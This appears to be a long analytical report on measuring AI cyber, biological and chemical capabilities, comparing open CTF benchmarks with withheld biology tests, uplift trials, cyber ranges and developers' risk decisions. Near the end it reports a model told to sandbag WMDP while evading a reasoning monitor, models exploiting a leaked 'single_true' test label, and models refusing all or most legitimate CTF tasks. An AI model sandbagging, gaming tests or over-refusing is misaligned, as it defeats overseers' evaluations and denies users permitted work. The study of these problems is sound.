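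Removing sensitive items, as Li and colleagues did with their quiz questions, would not help much here, because a reviewer who read all 658 challenges might find nothing dangerous in any one of them. Each is an old puzzle about a server that nobody uses. The hazard comes from having hundreds of working challenges, with an automatic check that shows which attempts succeeded and are worth copying.

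The trained model was still weaker than the best commercial models of its time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 37.2% on the same tasks. Someone with unrestricted access to a leading model would have little use for CTF-Dojo. It matters more for people who cannot get that access, or who want to run a model on their own computer, where no company can monitor them. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes it technically easier to train powerful hacking agents.

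### Do defenders gain as much?

Zhuo and colleagues reply that developers can use the same agents to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. They also argue that open research, together with safeguards, is still essential for improving defences.

Attackers and defenders may need the same skill, but an attacker needs only one flaw that still works on one worthwhile target, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch that does not break anything, and get users to install it. However, defenders can test software before releasing it, they usually have the source code, and large technology companies can afford far more computing power than most criminals.

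They can also make attacks harder without knowing about a particular flaw. When Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences in ExploitGym and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The researchers warn, however, that these defences are unlikely to be enough by themselves.

CTF-Dojo's results cannot show whether defenders gain as much as attackers, because all three of its test sets reward capturing flags and none tests repair. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects to test whether an agent can discover a flaw, demonstrate it and write a patch. Running this benchmark on a model before and after CTF training would show whether the training improves repair as much as attack.

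## Why do biology and chemistry publish substitutes instead of realistic tasks?

Biologists and chemists have no practice target as good as the made-up servers used in cybersecurity tests, so their public tests stop well short of the dangerous act. WMDP shows the difference clearly because one team decided what to publish in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues first asked specialists to flag any question they judged sensitive, and immediately excluded those questions. Because most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, the team had two more experts check every question in those fields for sensitive information, but did not do this for cybersecurity. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess the benchmark against US export controls, which restrict sharing some technical information as well as selling goods.

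The team also chose biology topics that would indicate what a model should not reveal but would add little risk if the questions were public. Some questions cover the history of biological weapons, including how past attackers spread them, but the team added nothing further on releasing a pandemic pathogen. The quiz is therefore least informative about this last stage of an attack.

### What the private questions showed

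Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about as well on the 122 withheld biology questions as on the public ones. Their scores on the two sets still matched after unlearning had lowered both. This second result is more informative because the team had not used questions from either set to alter the models. It suggests that both sets draw on the same body of knowledge, so a researcher who has only the public questions can estimate roughly how a model would score on the withheld ones.

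The check could still have missed a moderate difference between the sets, because a score of 65% on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The result also raises doubt about how much withholding the questions protected. Two models that anyone could download answered the withheld questions about as well as the published ones. Unless the models were guessing from the answer options, they had learned the sensitive material from ordinary training text.

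### When the answer is the hazard

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that information is increasingly a greater security concern in biology than physical material. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) gives the example of a laboratory that assembled a virus from commercially supplied DNA and published its methods. Nobody disputed that the experiment was physically harmless, but Esvelt was concerned about the published methods and about news articles that explained what else they made possible.

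A realistic biology task could have the same problem. To grade answers to a question about a dangerous procedure, an evaluator needs to know the correct answer, which is a working protocol. Anyone with the right materials and enough skill can use that protocol in a laboratory. The answer to a capture-the-flag task is less dangerous because the flag is useless outside the exercise. A write-up of the task may teach a technique that works elsewhere, but an attacker still has to find a real system with the same flaw.

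Nobody can take the protocol back, either. Esvelt warns that a single well-meaning scientist can release hazardous information "irretrievably". Biology also rarely has a fix as quick as a software patch. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine or treatment, if one is possible, and then health services have to distribute it.

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to publish, because it saves a bad actor the most work. They note that this piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Test designers most want to know whether a model can supply the hardest piece to find, but a question that tests this well has an answer that is especially dangerous to publish.

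The same paper also compares who could misuse different kinds of information. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. For biological information, the number of people who could misuse it varies, because using it may take money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge. By this measure alone, cybersecurity has the strongest case for secrecy. The case for publishing cyber tasks is instead that they use made-up targets, that software flaws can be repaired quickly, and that most flaws could do far less damage than a pandemic.

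### The three fields compared

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless practice target | A made-up server, which can include the whole break-in | Harmless organisms or software, which cover part of the work | Harmless compounds, which would cover part of the work |
| Where the danger lies | In using the skill on somebody's real system | Largely in the method, for people with the skill and materials | In the method, combined with materials that are hard to get |
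| Checking an answer | A program, usually within seconds | Expert judgement, or days to weeks of laboratory work | Expert judgement or laboratory analysis |
| Repair | Often within weeks, for users who install the patch | Often years, if a vaccine or treatment is possible | None for the toxicity itself, only protection and treatment |
| Legal limits | Bans on entering systems without permission | Bans on acquiring certain agents or genes | Bans on the weapons and controls on some materials |
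| Already public | Most old challenges and many solutions | Many research papers, but much less practical know-how | Much basic chemistry, but less on the most sensitive steps |

The last row is a rough judgement, not a measurement.

Legal limits affect how researchers can demonstrate a problem. A security researcher who finds a software flaw often proves that it matters by exploiting it on a test machine. But *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises biologists who find a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. Acquiring even part of a dangerous agent could be a crime, even for someone who only wants to improve the screening.

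### Chemistry has the thinnest evidence

The argument for secrecy is weaker in chemistry than in biology because the worst case is usually smaller. A toxic chemical can't reproduce, so the harm it does is limited by the amount somebody makes, while a pathogen can spread from person to person. But nobody can make a compound less toxic the way a developer can patch a software flaw.

Materials and facilities also seem to matter more. Li and colleagues divide a chemical attack into five stages, from obtaining materials to using the weapon. They expect an attacker to have trouble buying from large suppliers and note that some reactions are much harder without a well-equipped laboratory. A multiple-choice quiz can test whether a model can identify these obstacles, but not whether its advice would help someone overcome them.

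The chemistry quiz is also small. The first version had 412 questions, of which nearly a third covered general knowledge and only 20 covered purification. If a model got half of those 20 right, its score would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the quiz can't show with any confidence which stages a model could help with.

Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge from models because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They also did not report a comparison with private chemistry questions. A chemist could design a more realistic test by asking people to make a harmless compound that is about as hard to make as a dangerous one, but no published trial of this kind has been found.

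### Tests closer to laboratory work

Biology has more substitutes. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests of knowledge from tests of applied capability, in which a model has to do something useful for research. It classes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as a test of applied capability. The VCT's questions are about how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses, and the test compares models with human experts.

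*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that VCT has 279 questions and excludes explicitly hazardous material. The model must interpret an image in 172 of the questions. Experts scored 21.1% on the other 107, which are text-only, so a model could beat the experts on these and still get most of them wrong. The report cautions against reading a score on the text questions as a score on the whole test.

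A newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. This focus makes the test a closer proxy for dangerous capability, but probably also makes its questions and answers more sensitive.

Other substitutes exist only in software. LAB-Bench tests research skills such as searching the literature, reading figures and understanding protocols, and Marshall and colleagues note that it is meant to track scientific usefulness, not just risk. ABC-Bench is closer to a CTF task because it gives agents multi-step biosecurity-related tasks, including programming liquid-handling robots. An agent can do this work without touching a dangerous organism, but a successful experiment takes more than writing the robot's program.

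### A trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who do not, instead of testing a model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in two randomly assigned groups. Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous requests, were switched off.

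Hong and colleagues modelled their five tasks on the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They gave participants goals but no protocols, so participants had to find suitable methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. To keep the trial safe, the researchers used harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that someone who completed all five would not have carried out one continuous process.

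Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) succeeded on the three central tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so this is no reason to conclude that AI made people worse at the work.

The trial is also weak evidence that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

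The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks in a post-hoc analysis, meaning one they had not originally planned. Their statistical model estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest handicap, no effect, or more than a doubling. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat. People with AI help also tended to get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

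This trial is more informative than another quiz because Hong and colleagues chose the AI models partly for their high scores on VCT and similar tests, yet the models did not give novices a large gain. One likely reason is that experts wrote the test questions in technical terms that a novice may not know. The models also often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, which a novice may not recognize as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

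The result is weaker evidence about people who already have laboratory training, since they can ask better questions and recognise mistakes. It also comes from mid-2025 models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case.

Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. Marshall and colleagues describe uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and conclude that these studies can't replace tests of the models themselves.

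The trial suggests one way to publish a fairly realistic biology task. Hong and colleagues described the goals and how they measured success without having to publish a protocol for a dangerous organism. Similarly, a CTF task can be checked using only the flag, without the method. But anyone can run that check on a laptop, while checking a biological result takes a laboratory.

### Does withholding achieve enough?

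Critics can object that much of the sensitive material is already public and stays public when a question is left out of a benchmark. Li and colleagues wrote many of their biology questions from open-access papers, and they say some of the topics mostly involve knowledge that a low-skilled person could find in ordinary online sources.

Esvelt replies that repeating public information still adds to the risk. Each citation or link makes the dangerous details a little easier to find, even if it seems harmless on its own. For this reason, he left the references out of one paragraph of his own article. A benchmark could add more risk than a citation because it collects scattered facts in one place and experts confirm which answers are right.

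Lewis and colleagues offer a more useful standard, which is how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. A question about a well-known published fact adds almost nothing, so the case for withholding it is weak. A tested solution to a problem that stops most novices could add a lot, even if every paper on the subject is public. The objection is therefore convincing for much of a knowledge quiz, but not for a realistic laboratory task with a full set of answers.

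Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which scientists reported a new type of toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. A journal let the scientists withhold the toxin's genetic sequence because no antitoxin had yet been developed. Software researchers similarly keep a flaw quiet until a patch is ready, but they can tell the company that maintains the program, while no single organisation is responsible for producing an antitoxin. Withholding the sequence reduced the number of groups that could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

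Errors in a private test can go undiscovered because outsiders can't check it as they checked Cybench. The BioTIER paper, for example, reports that most models' safeguards failed on one topic, but withholds the topic's name for safety. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means readers have to trust the researchers' description of the problem.

Another objection is that biology and cybersecurity differ only in degree. Cyber researchers withhold some agents and attack transcripts, while biologists have published more than a thousand WMDP questions. Hong and colleagues also showed that people can practise relevant skills on harmless organisms, much as hackers practise on made-up servers.

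This is correct, and Lewis and colleagues similarly say that no clear line separates hazardous biological information from the rest. But the difference in degree is large enough to affect what a test can measure. A made-up server can include everything from the first request to the flag. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and for safety it did not let participants join the steps together. A real attempt may fail at one of these omitted parts, or AI help may matter most there.

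### Access by tiers

Checking who gets access to hazardous information is an option between full publication and complete secrecy. Lewis and colleagues suggested in 2018 that such checks could help legitimate researchers more than attackers, and several proposals from 2026 apply this idea to AI.

BioTIER is a set of 542 expert-written prompts for testing when models refuse biological requests. Marshall and colleagues sort the prompts by risk. They want models to refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts, except when specially vetted biosecurity specialists are checking what a model can still do. Verified researchers could get answers to another 149 prompts about research that could be misused. Everyone should get answers to the remaining 144, which are harmless. The team offers the benchmark to AI developers for testing models before release.

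*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses access to specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. Developers can let anyone download a model, restrict it to vetted researchers, or keep it on their own servers. Access controls are especially important for specialised models because these models can't assess a user's intentions or refuse a request.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for the data used to train such models, with stricter controls on data that could teach a model more dangerous abilities.

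| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not covered below, which is most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in certain viruses | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
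| 4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would run their programs inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems for patient records. A similar system could hold a private biology test and release only the scores. This would be easiest for models that anyone can download, because a company may not want to put its own model on someone else's computer.

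There is some evidence that controlling data affects what models can do. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models that performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. But when researchers trained one of those models further on data from human viruses, it got better at predicting related sequences. Leaving the data out is therefore weak protection if anyone can download it and train the model on it, which is one reason to control access to the data itself.

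The proposal covers only newly created data, not the papers and sequences that are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that the most dangerous abilities depend on data from experiments that show how a virus behaves. They acknowledge that some models make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if this approach works well enough. The rules would also need support from every country with major biological laboratories, because data that one country restricts could be freely available from another.

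## Is AI cyber capability better measured than biological and chemical capability as a result?

Cyber capability is better measured than biological and chemical capability, but only partly because its tests are open. Open tasks have let outsiders find errors and compare models from different companies. But these tasks quickly stop being useful, and many of the tests that still challenge the best models are now private, as they are in biology. A more lasting advantage is that an evaluator can let a model attack a real browser on a laboratory computer and see whether it gets in, while no biology test can safely come that close to the harmful activity it is meant to assess.

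### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can correct a benchmark's mistakes when they have its tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed CyberGym for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions too vague to work from. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a public test of finding flaws in browser engines, did not reliably identify which flaw an agent had triggered. OpenAI built a stricter grader and told the benchmark's maintainer.

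Private biology tests depend on their owners to find such faults. In one that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that only one would, but some versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". OpenAI discovered the leak by reading transcripts and, to its credit, reported it. Because the data were proprietary, nobody else could have noticed the fault if OpenAI had missed it.

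Open tasks also make it easier to follow progress over several years, such as the rise from 17.5% to 100% on Cybench. Progress is harder to follow on OpenAI's virology test, which uses questions from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes 350 questions and an average human score of 40%. The Astra card describes 322 questions and an average expert score of 22.1%. An outsider can't rerun the older models on the newer version to connect the two sets of results.

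Some cyber tests are only partly open. OpenAI's CTF set consisted of publicly available challenges, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that the company did not disclose which ones. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the set with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. It reran two older models on the new set to provide a baseline, which outsiders could not have done.

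### From chat questions to simulated networks

AISI has changed its cyber tests twice since 2023 to keep up with the models. It started by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to CTF tasks and later added cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI explains that it added ranges because a real attack may take dozens of steps across several machines.

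AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. To steal data from a protected internal database, the agent has to find its way around the network, steal credentials and move from one machine to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a failed attempt still shows how far the agent got. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

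In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between checkpoints. If both versions had the same 45% chance of success, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it until the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

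AISI is clear about what its ranges leave out:

- The agent starts with access to the network, so it does not have to get in from outside.
- The networks are small, weakly defended and deliberately vulnerable.
- No defenders respond to the attack, and common defensive tools are missing.
- The agent loses nothing by taking actions that would set off a security alert.

These omissions make the ranges easier than many real targets. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

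AISI limits each attempt on the narrower CTF suite to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how long a task models can complete. Mythos Preview still succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate an estimate. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it makes the published trend understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

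### How near-perfect scores hid a difference

After Mythos Preview appeared, some people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two uncertainty ranges overlap, at 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months.

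Epoch says the difference was hard to see because some of the early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and because many of the benchmarks were close to saturated, which leaves little room between the scores of strong models. Suppose a test has 90 easy tasks, five hard ones and five faulty ones that can't be solved. A model that solves all the easy tasks but none of the hard ones scores 90%, while a model that also solves all the hard ones scores only 95%.

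Newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench left more room for scores to rise and showed a much wider gap. Epoch also adjusted for tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 60% to 70% of its flaws could lead to a full attack, so Epoch treated 65% as the highest possible score. This raises Mythos Preview's score from 17.5% to about 27%.

The index is a good argument for publishing scores, but outsiders can't rerun all of it because it includes private tests from AISI, Irregular, OpenAI and the security company XBOW. Epoch had to read some of the scores off charts, and the index leaves out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

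It also mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws, rather than how well it finds them. Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations using Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing power. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview found one minor new flaw in it.

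### Cyber tests are becoming private too

*CyScenarioBench*, one of the private tests in Epoch's index, was built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. It studies real attacks, maps the decisions the attackers faced and builds new environments around similar choices. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, and monitoring tools that react to what it does, so the test covers some of what AISI's ranges lack. Irregular acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce real defenders, and that its methods for tracking how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

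A private test can still support comparisons between companies if one organisation runs it or checks that the results are comparable. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that different developers' CyScenarioBench scores were comparable. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% and Gemini 3 Pro completed none. GPT-6 Astra later averaged 59%.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that Irregular had released another benchmark in late June. This was probably FrontierCyber, which has models attack current software and devices with no deliberately planted weaknesses. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular says Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

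| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. The difficulty ratings therefore don't seem to reflect how hard these challenges are for AI models. On an open benchmark, someone could look at the tasks and find out why, but Irregular withholds technical details of the flaws Astra found because some may still be present in systems people use.

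OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is even closer to the problem in biology. It has 22 CTF-style challenges, much like Cybench, but all except one involve flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. Astra captured 10 of the flags and Sol captured one. OpenAI won't name the software until the makers have had time to repair it. A solution would help someone attack real users, so the argument that CTF answers are useless outside the exercise does not apply.

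Governments are moving in the same direction. Axios reported that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing the most capable models. AISI has released parts of its evaluation software but says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all of its methods.

### What developers relied on when they decided

A developer's decision about how dangerous a model is shows how much weight the developer gives each kind of evidence. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels that trigger safeguards, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Anthropic judges chemical and biological risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

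| Model and date | Decision | Main evidence | Did open tests settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology and chemistry: High, as a precaution | Mostly private biology questions and expert judgement | No |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Cyber: below High | Public CTF challenges in an undisclosed selection, two private ranges | Partly |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyber: High, as a precaution | OpenAI's tests for High included its CTF set and CVE-Bench | No |
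| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Catastrophic chemical and biological risk: low or very low | Expert testing, two uplift trials and automated tests | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber: Critical | Attacks on real software, public and private benchmarks | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Biology and chemistry: High, not Critical | Biology tests, many with unpublished questions or data | No |

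OpenAI reached its first two High decisions in much the same way. For ChatGPT agent, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models had already been close to the threshold. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, but could not rule it out. Although cybersecurity had more open tests than biology, OpenAI did not reach a firmer answer there.

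Saturation helps explain why. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's best CTF score rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Low scores had helped OpenAI place ChatGPT agent below its High capability threshold. OpenAI could not use a score of 76% to rule out High capability, but success on practice challenges did not prove that a model could cause severe harm either. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both its CTF set and CVE-Bench, a set of vulnerable web applications, because models had saturated them.

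Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. But Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its cyber skills, though its policy did not require this. The card cites the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, which is a more direct reason for withholding it than a perfect Cybench score.

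### The evidence for the Critical decision

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it. A model can reach this level by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turning them into working attacks without human help.

A benchmark of known flaws can't establish that a model can exploit flaws it hasn't seen. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to *GPT-6 Astra* on noze, an Italian site that reproduces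 OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol 11.5%. The fall from 100% probably overstates the effect of memory, because the original score gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds and partial credit for intermediate steps, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success.

More direct evidence came from experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Within 29 hours, it broke out of a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate experiment, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

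Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results. The two may define "fully hardened" differently. OpenAI also allowed web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without public internet access. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy because neither organisation has published enough detail to repeat the tests. OpenAI also describes in-house successes on only two targets, which is weak evidence for a claim about "many" systems, although Irregular reports previously unknown flaws in other kinds of software.

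Even so, a working attack on a current browser is much stronger evidence than a quiz score. It demonstrates a large part of the ability the threshold describes, and OpenAI could report the flaws to the browser's makers.

### Why the biology result is less certain

OpenAI did not rate Astra as Critical in biology because the model fell short on all four tests for that level. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says that threshold was difficult to set and bases it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Relying on this score means assuming that a model that does badly on the test would also struggle to design something dangerous, since the protein itself is not a threat.

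A low score is also easier to fake than a working attack. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP questions and avoid detection. A program that read the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it held back in the biology tests, but it does make low scores less reassuring.

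The evidence for High is also incomplete. Astra scored 63% on a private 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, or 90% if OpenAI counts refusals and incomplete safe answers as correct. The expert threshold is 80%, so whether Astra passed depends on how it would have answered the about 16 questions that it refused or answered incompletely.

Chemical capability is measured even less well than biological capability. OpenAI rates the two together and uses biology tests as indicators for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a High rating for the combined category is weak evidence of what a model can do in chemistry.

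### Choosing between replication and secrecy

A trusted tester can do some of the checking that secrecy prevents. SecureBio ran its own virology test on Astra and measured 57.8%, excluding questions the model refused. OpenAI measured 55.8% on its set of SecureBio questions, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. The figures are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI's result was not unusual. Everyone else still has to trust that SecureBio wrote good questions.

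A cybersecurity task may need to stay secret only temporarily, because it becomes much safer to publish once most users have installed the patch. New flaws also provide a steady supply of tasks, which let OpenAI replace ExploitBench within months. A dangerous laboratory method does not become safe after 90 days, so biologists may have to keep a realistic question private indefinitely.

Publishing tasks after a delay would let outsiders look for exposed flags and faulty grading, as Milner and colleagues did with Cybench. But the published tasks would be a worse test of the next model, which may have learned the solutions in training. Developers could keep some fresh tasks private for new models and release them later for inspection, but outsiders could then check the evidence for a decision only after the developer had made it.

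## What can either kind of test say about refusal?

Neither a quiz nor a capture-the-flag task shows whether a model would refuse to help an attacker. A quiz has no user for the model to refuse, and the user in a capture-the-flag task wants something legitimate, so refusing that user is a mistake. A few researchers have built separate refusal tests for cybersecurity, and these suggest that the models that refuse attackers most often also refuse many defenders.

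### A quiz has nobody to refuse

WMDP-Cyber contains no request that a well-behaved model ought to decline. Refusal makes sense only when somebody asks for something with a purpose, and the quiz questions come from a test file with no hint of who wants the answers or why. Each answer is also a single letter, which would not help anyone attack a computer.

The scoring method would hide a refusal anyway, because it always selects one of the four letters as the model's answer, even if the model would have started a written reply with an apology. If an evaluator instead lets the model write a full reply, a program looking for the right letter marks a refusal as wrong because it contains no answer letter.

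A score near 25% can therefore mean that the model never learned the material, that unlearning suppressed it, or that the model declined to answer. Pan and Wang's ICCU, which adds refusal rules to an unaltered model, shows how hard these can be to tell apart. It groups the unwanted questions by topic, and a language model writes a refusal rule for each group. If a new question is close to one of the groups, the tested model reads the nearest rules and chooses among the four answers and a fifth option, E, for "this matches a rule". The scoring program replaces every E with a random letter from A to D.

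That last step turns a refusal into a guess. Qwen3-14B originally scored 57.9% on WMDP-Cyber. With ICCU it picked E on 88.8% of the questions. If it was right a quarter of the time on those and kept its original accuracy on the rest, its score would be:

0.888 × 0.25 + 0.112 × 0.579 = 0.287

The published score is also 28.7%, so refusals can account for the whole drop in accuracy. Pan and Wang say that the knowledge stays in the model's weights, and they list the refusal rate under the accuracy. Someone who saw only the accuracy could not tell whether the model had lost the knowledge or was refusing to answer.

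| Version of Qwen3-14B | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9% | 74.7% | Nothing |
| Gradient ascent | 27.8% | 23.9% | Training against the unwanted text ruined its general knowledge too |
| ICCU | 28.7% | 73.3% | It kept its knowledge and declined most of the questions |

Even the refusal rate is hard to interpret. Pan and Wang count every refused WMDP question as a success, but defenders need much of the same knowledge, so many of these refusals could equally be mistakes. They also check for side effects using MMLU, where this version of ICCU refused only 2.8% of questions. But computer security is just one of MMLU's many subjects, so a low average could hide a high refusal rate on harmless security questions.

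### Declining a practice task is a mistake

The owner of the server in a CTF task wants the agent to capture the flag, so an agent that declines has refused a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, which is over-refusal. Cybench can record over-refusal, but it contains no request that a model should refuse. A model's attempts at all 40 tasks therefore don't show whether it distinguishes exercises from real attacks or would attack any target.

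After Zhang and colleagues told the models that the work was a cybersecurity challenge, only two of the eight, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still refused on ethical grounds. This was true, but the models had no way to check it, so the drop in refusals does not show that they could tell a real exercise from a task falsely described as one.

Refusals can now greatly lower a model's score on capture-the-flag tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each model three attempts at 39 Cybench tasks, 117 attempts in all, and counted refusals as failures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 before running any commands and scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, while the older GPT-5.5 refused seven and scored 94.1%. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which anyone can download, refused none and scored 86.4%.

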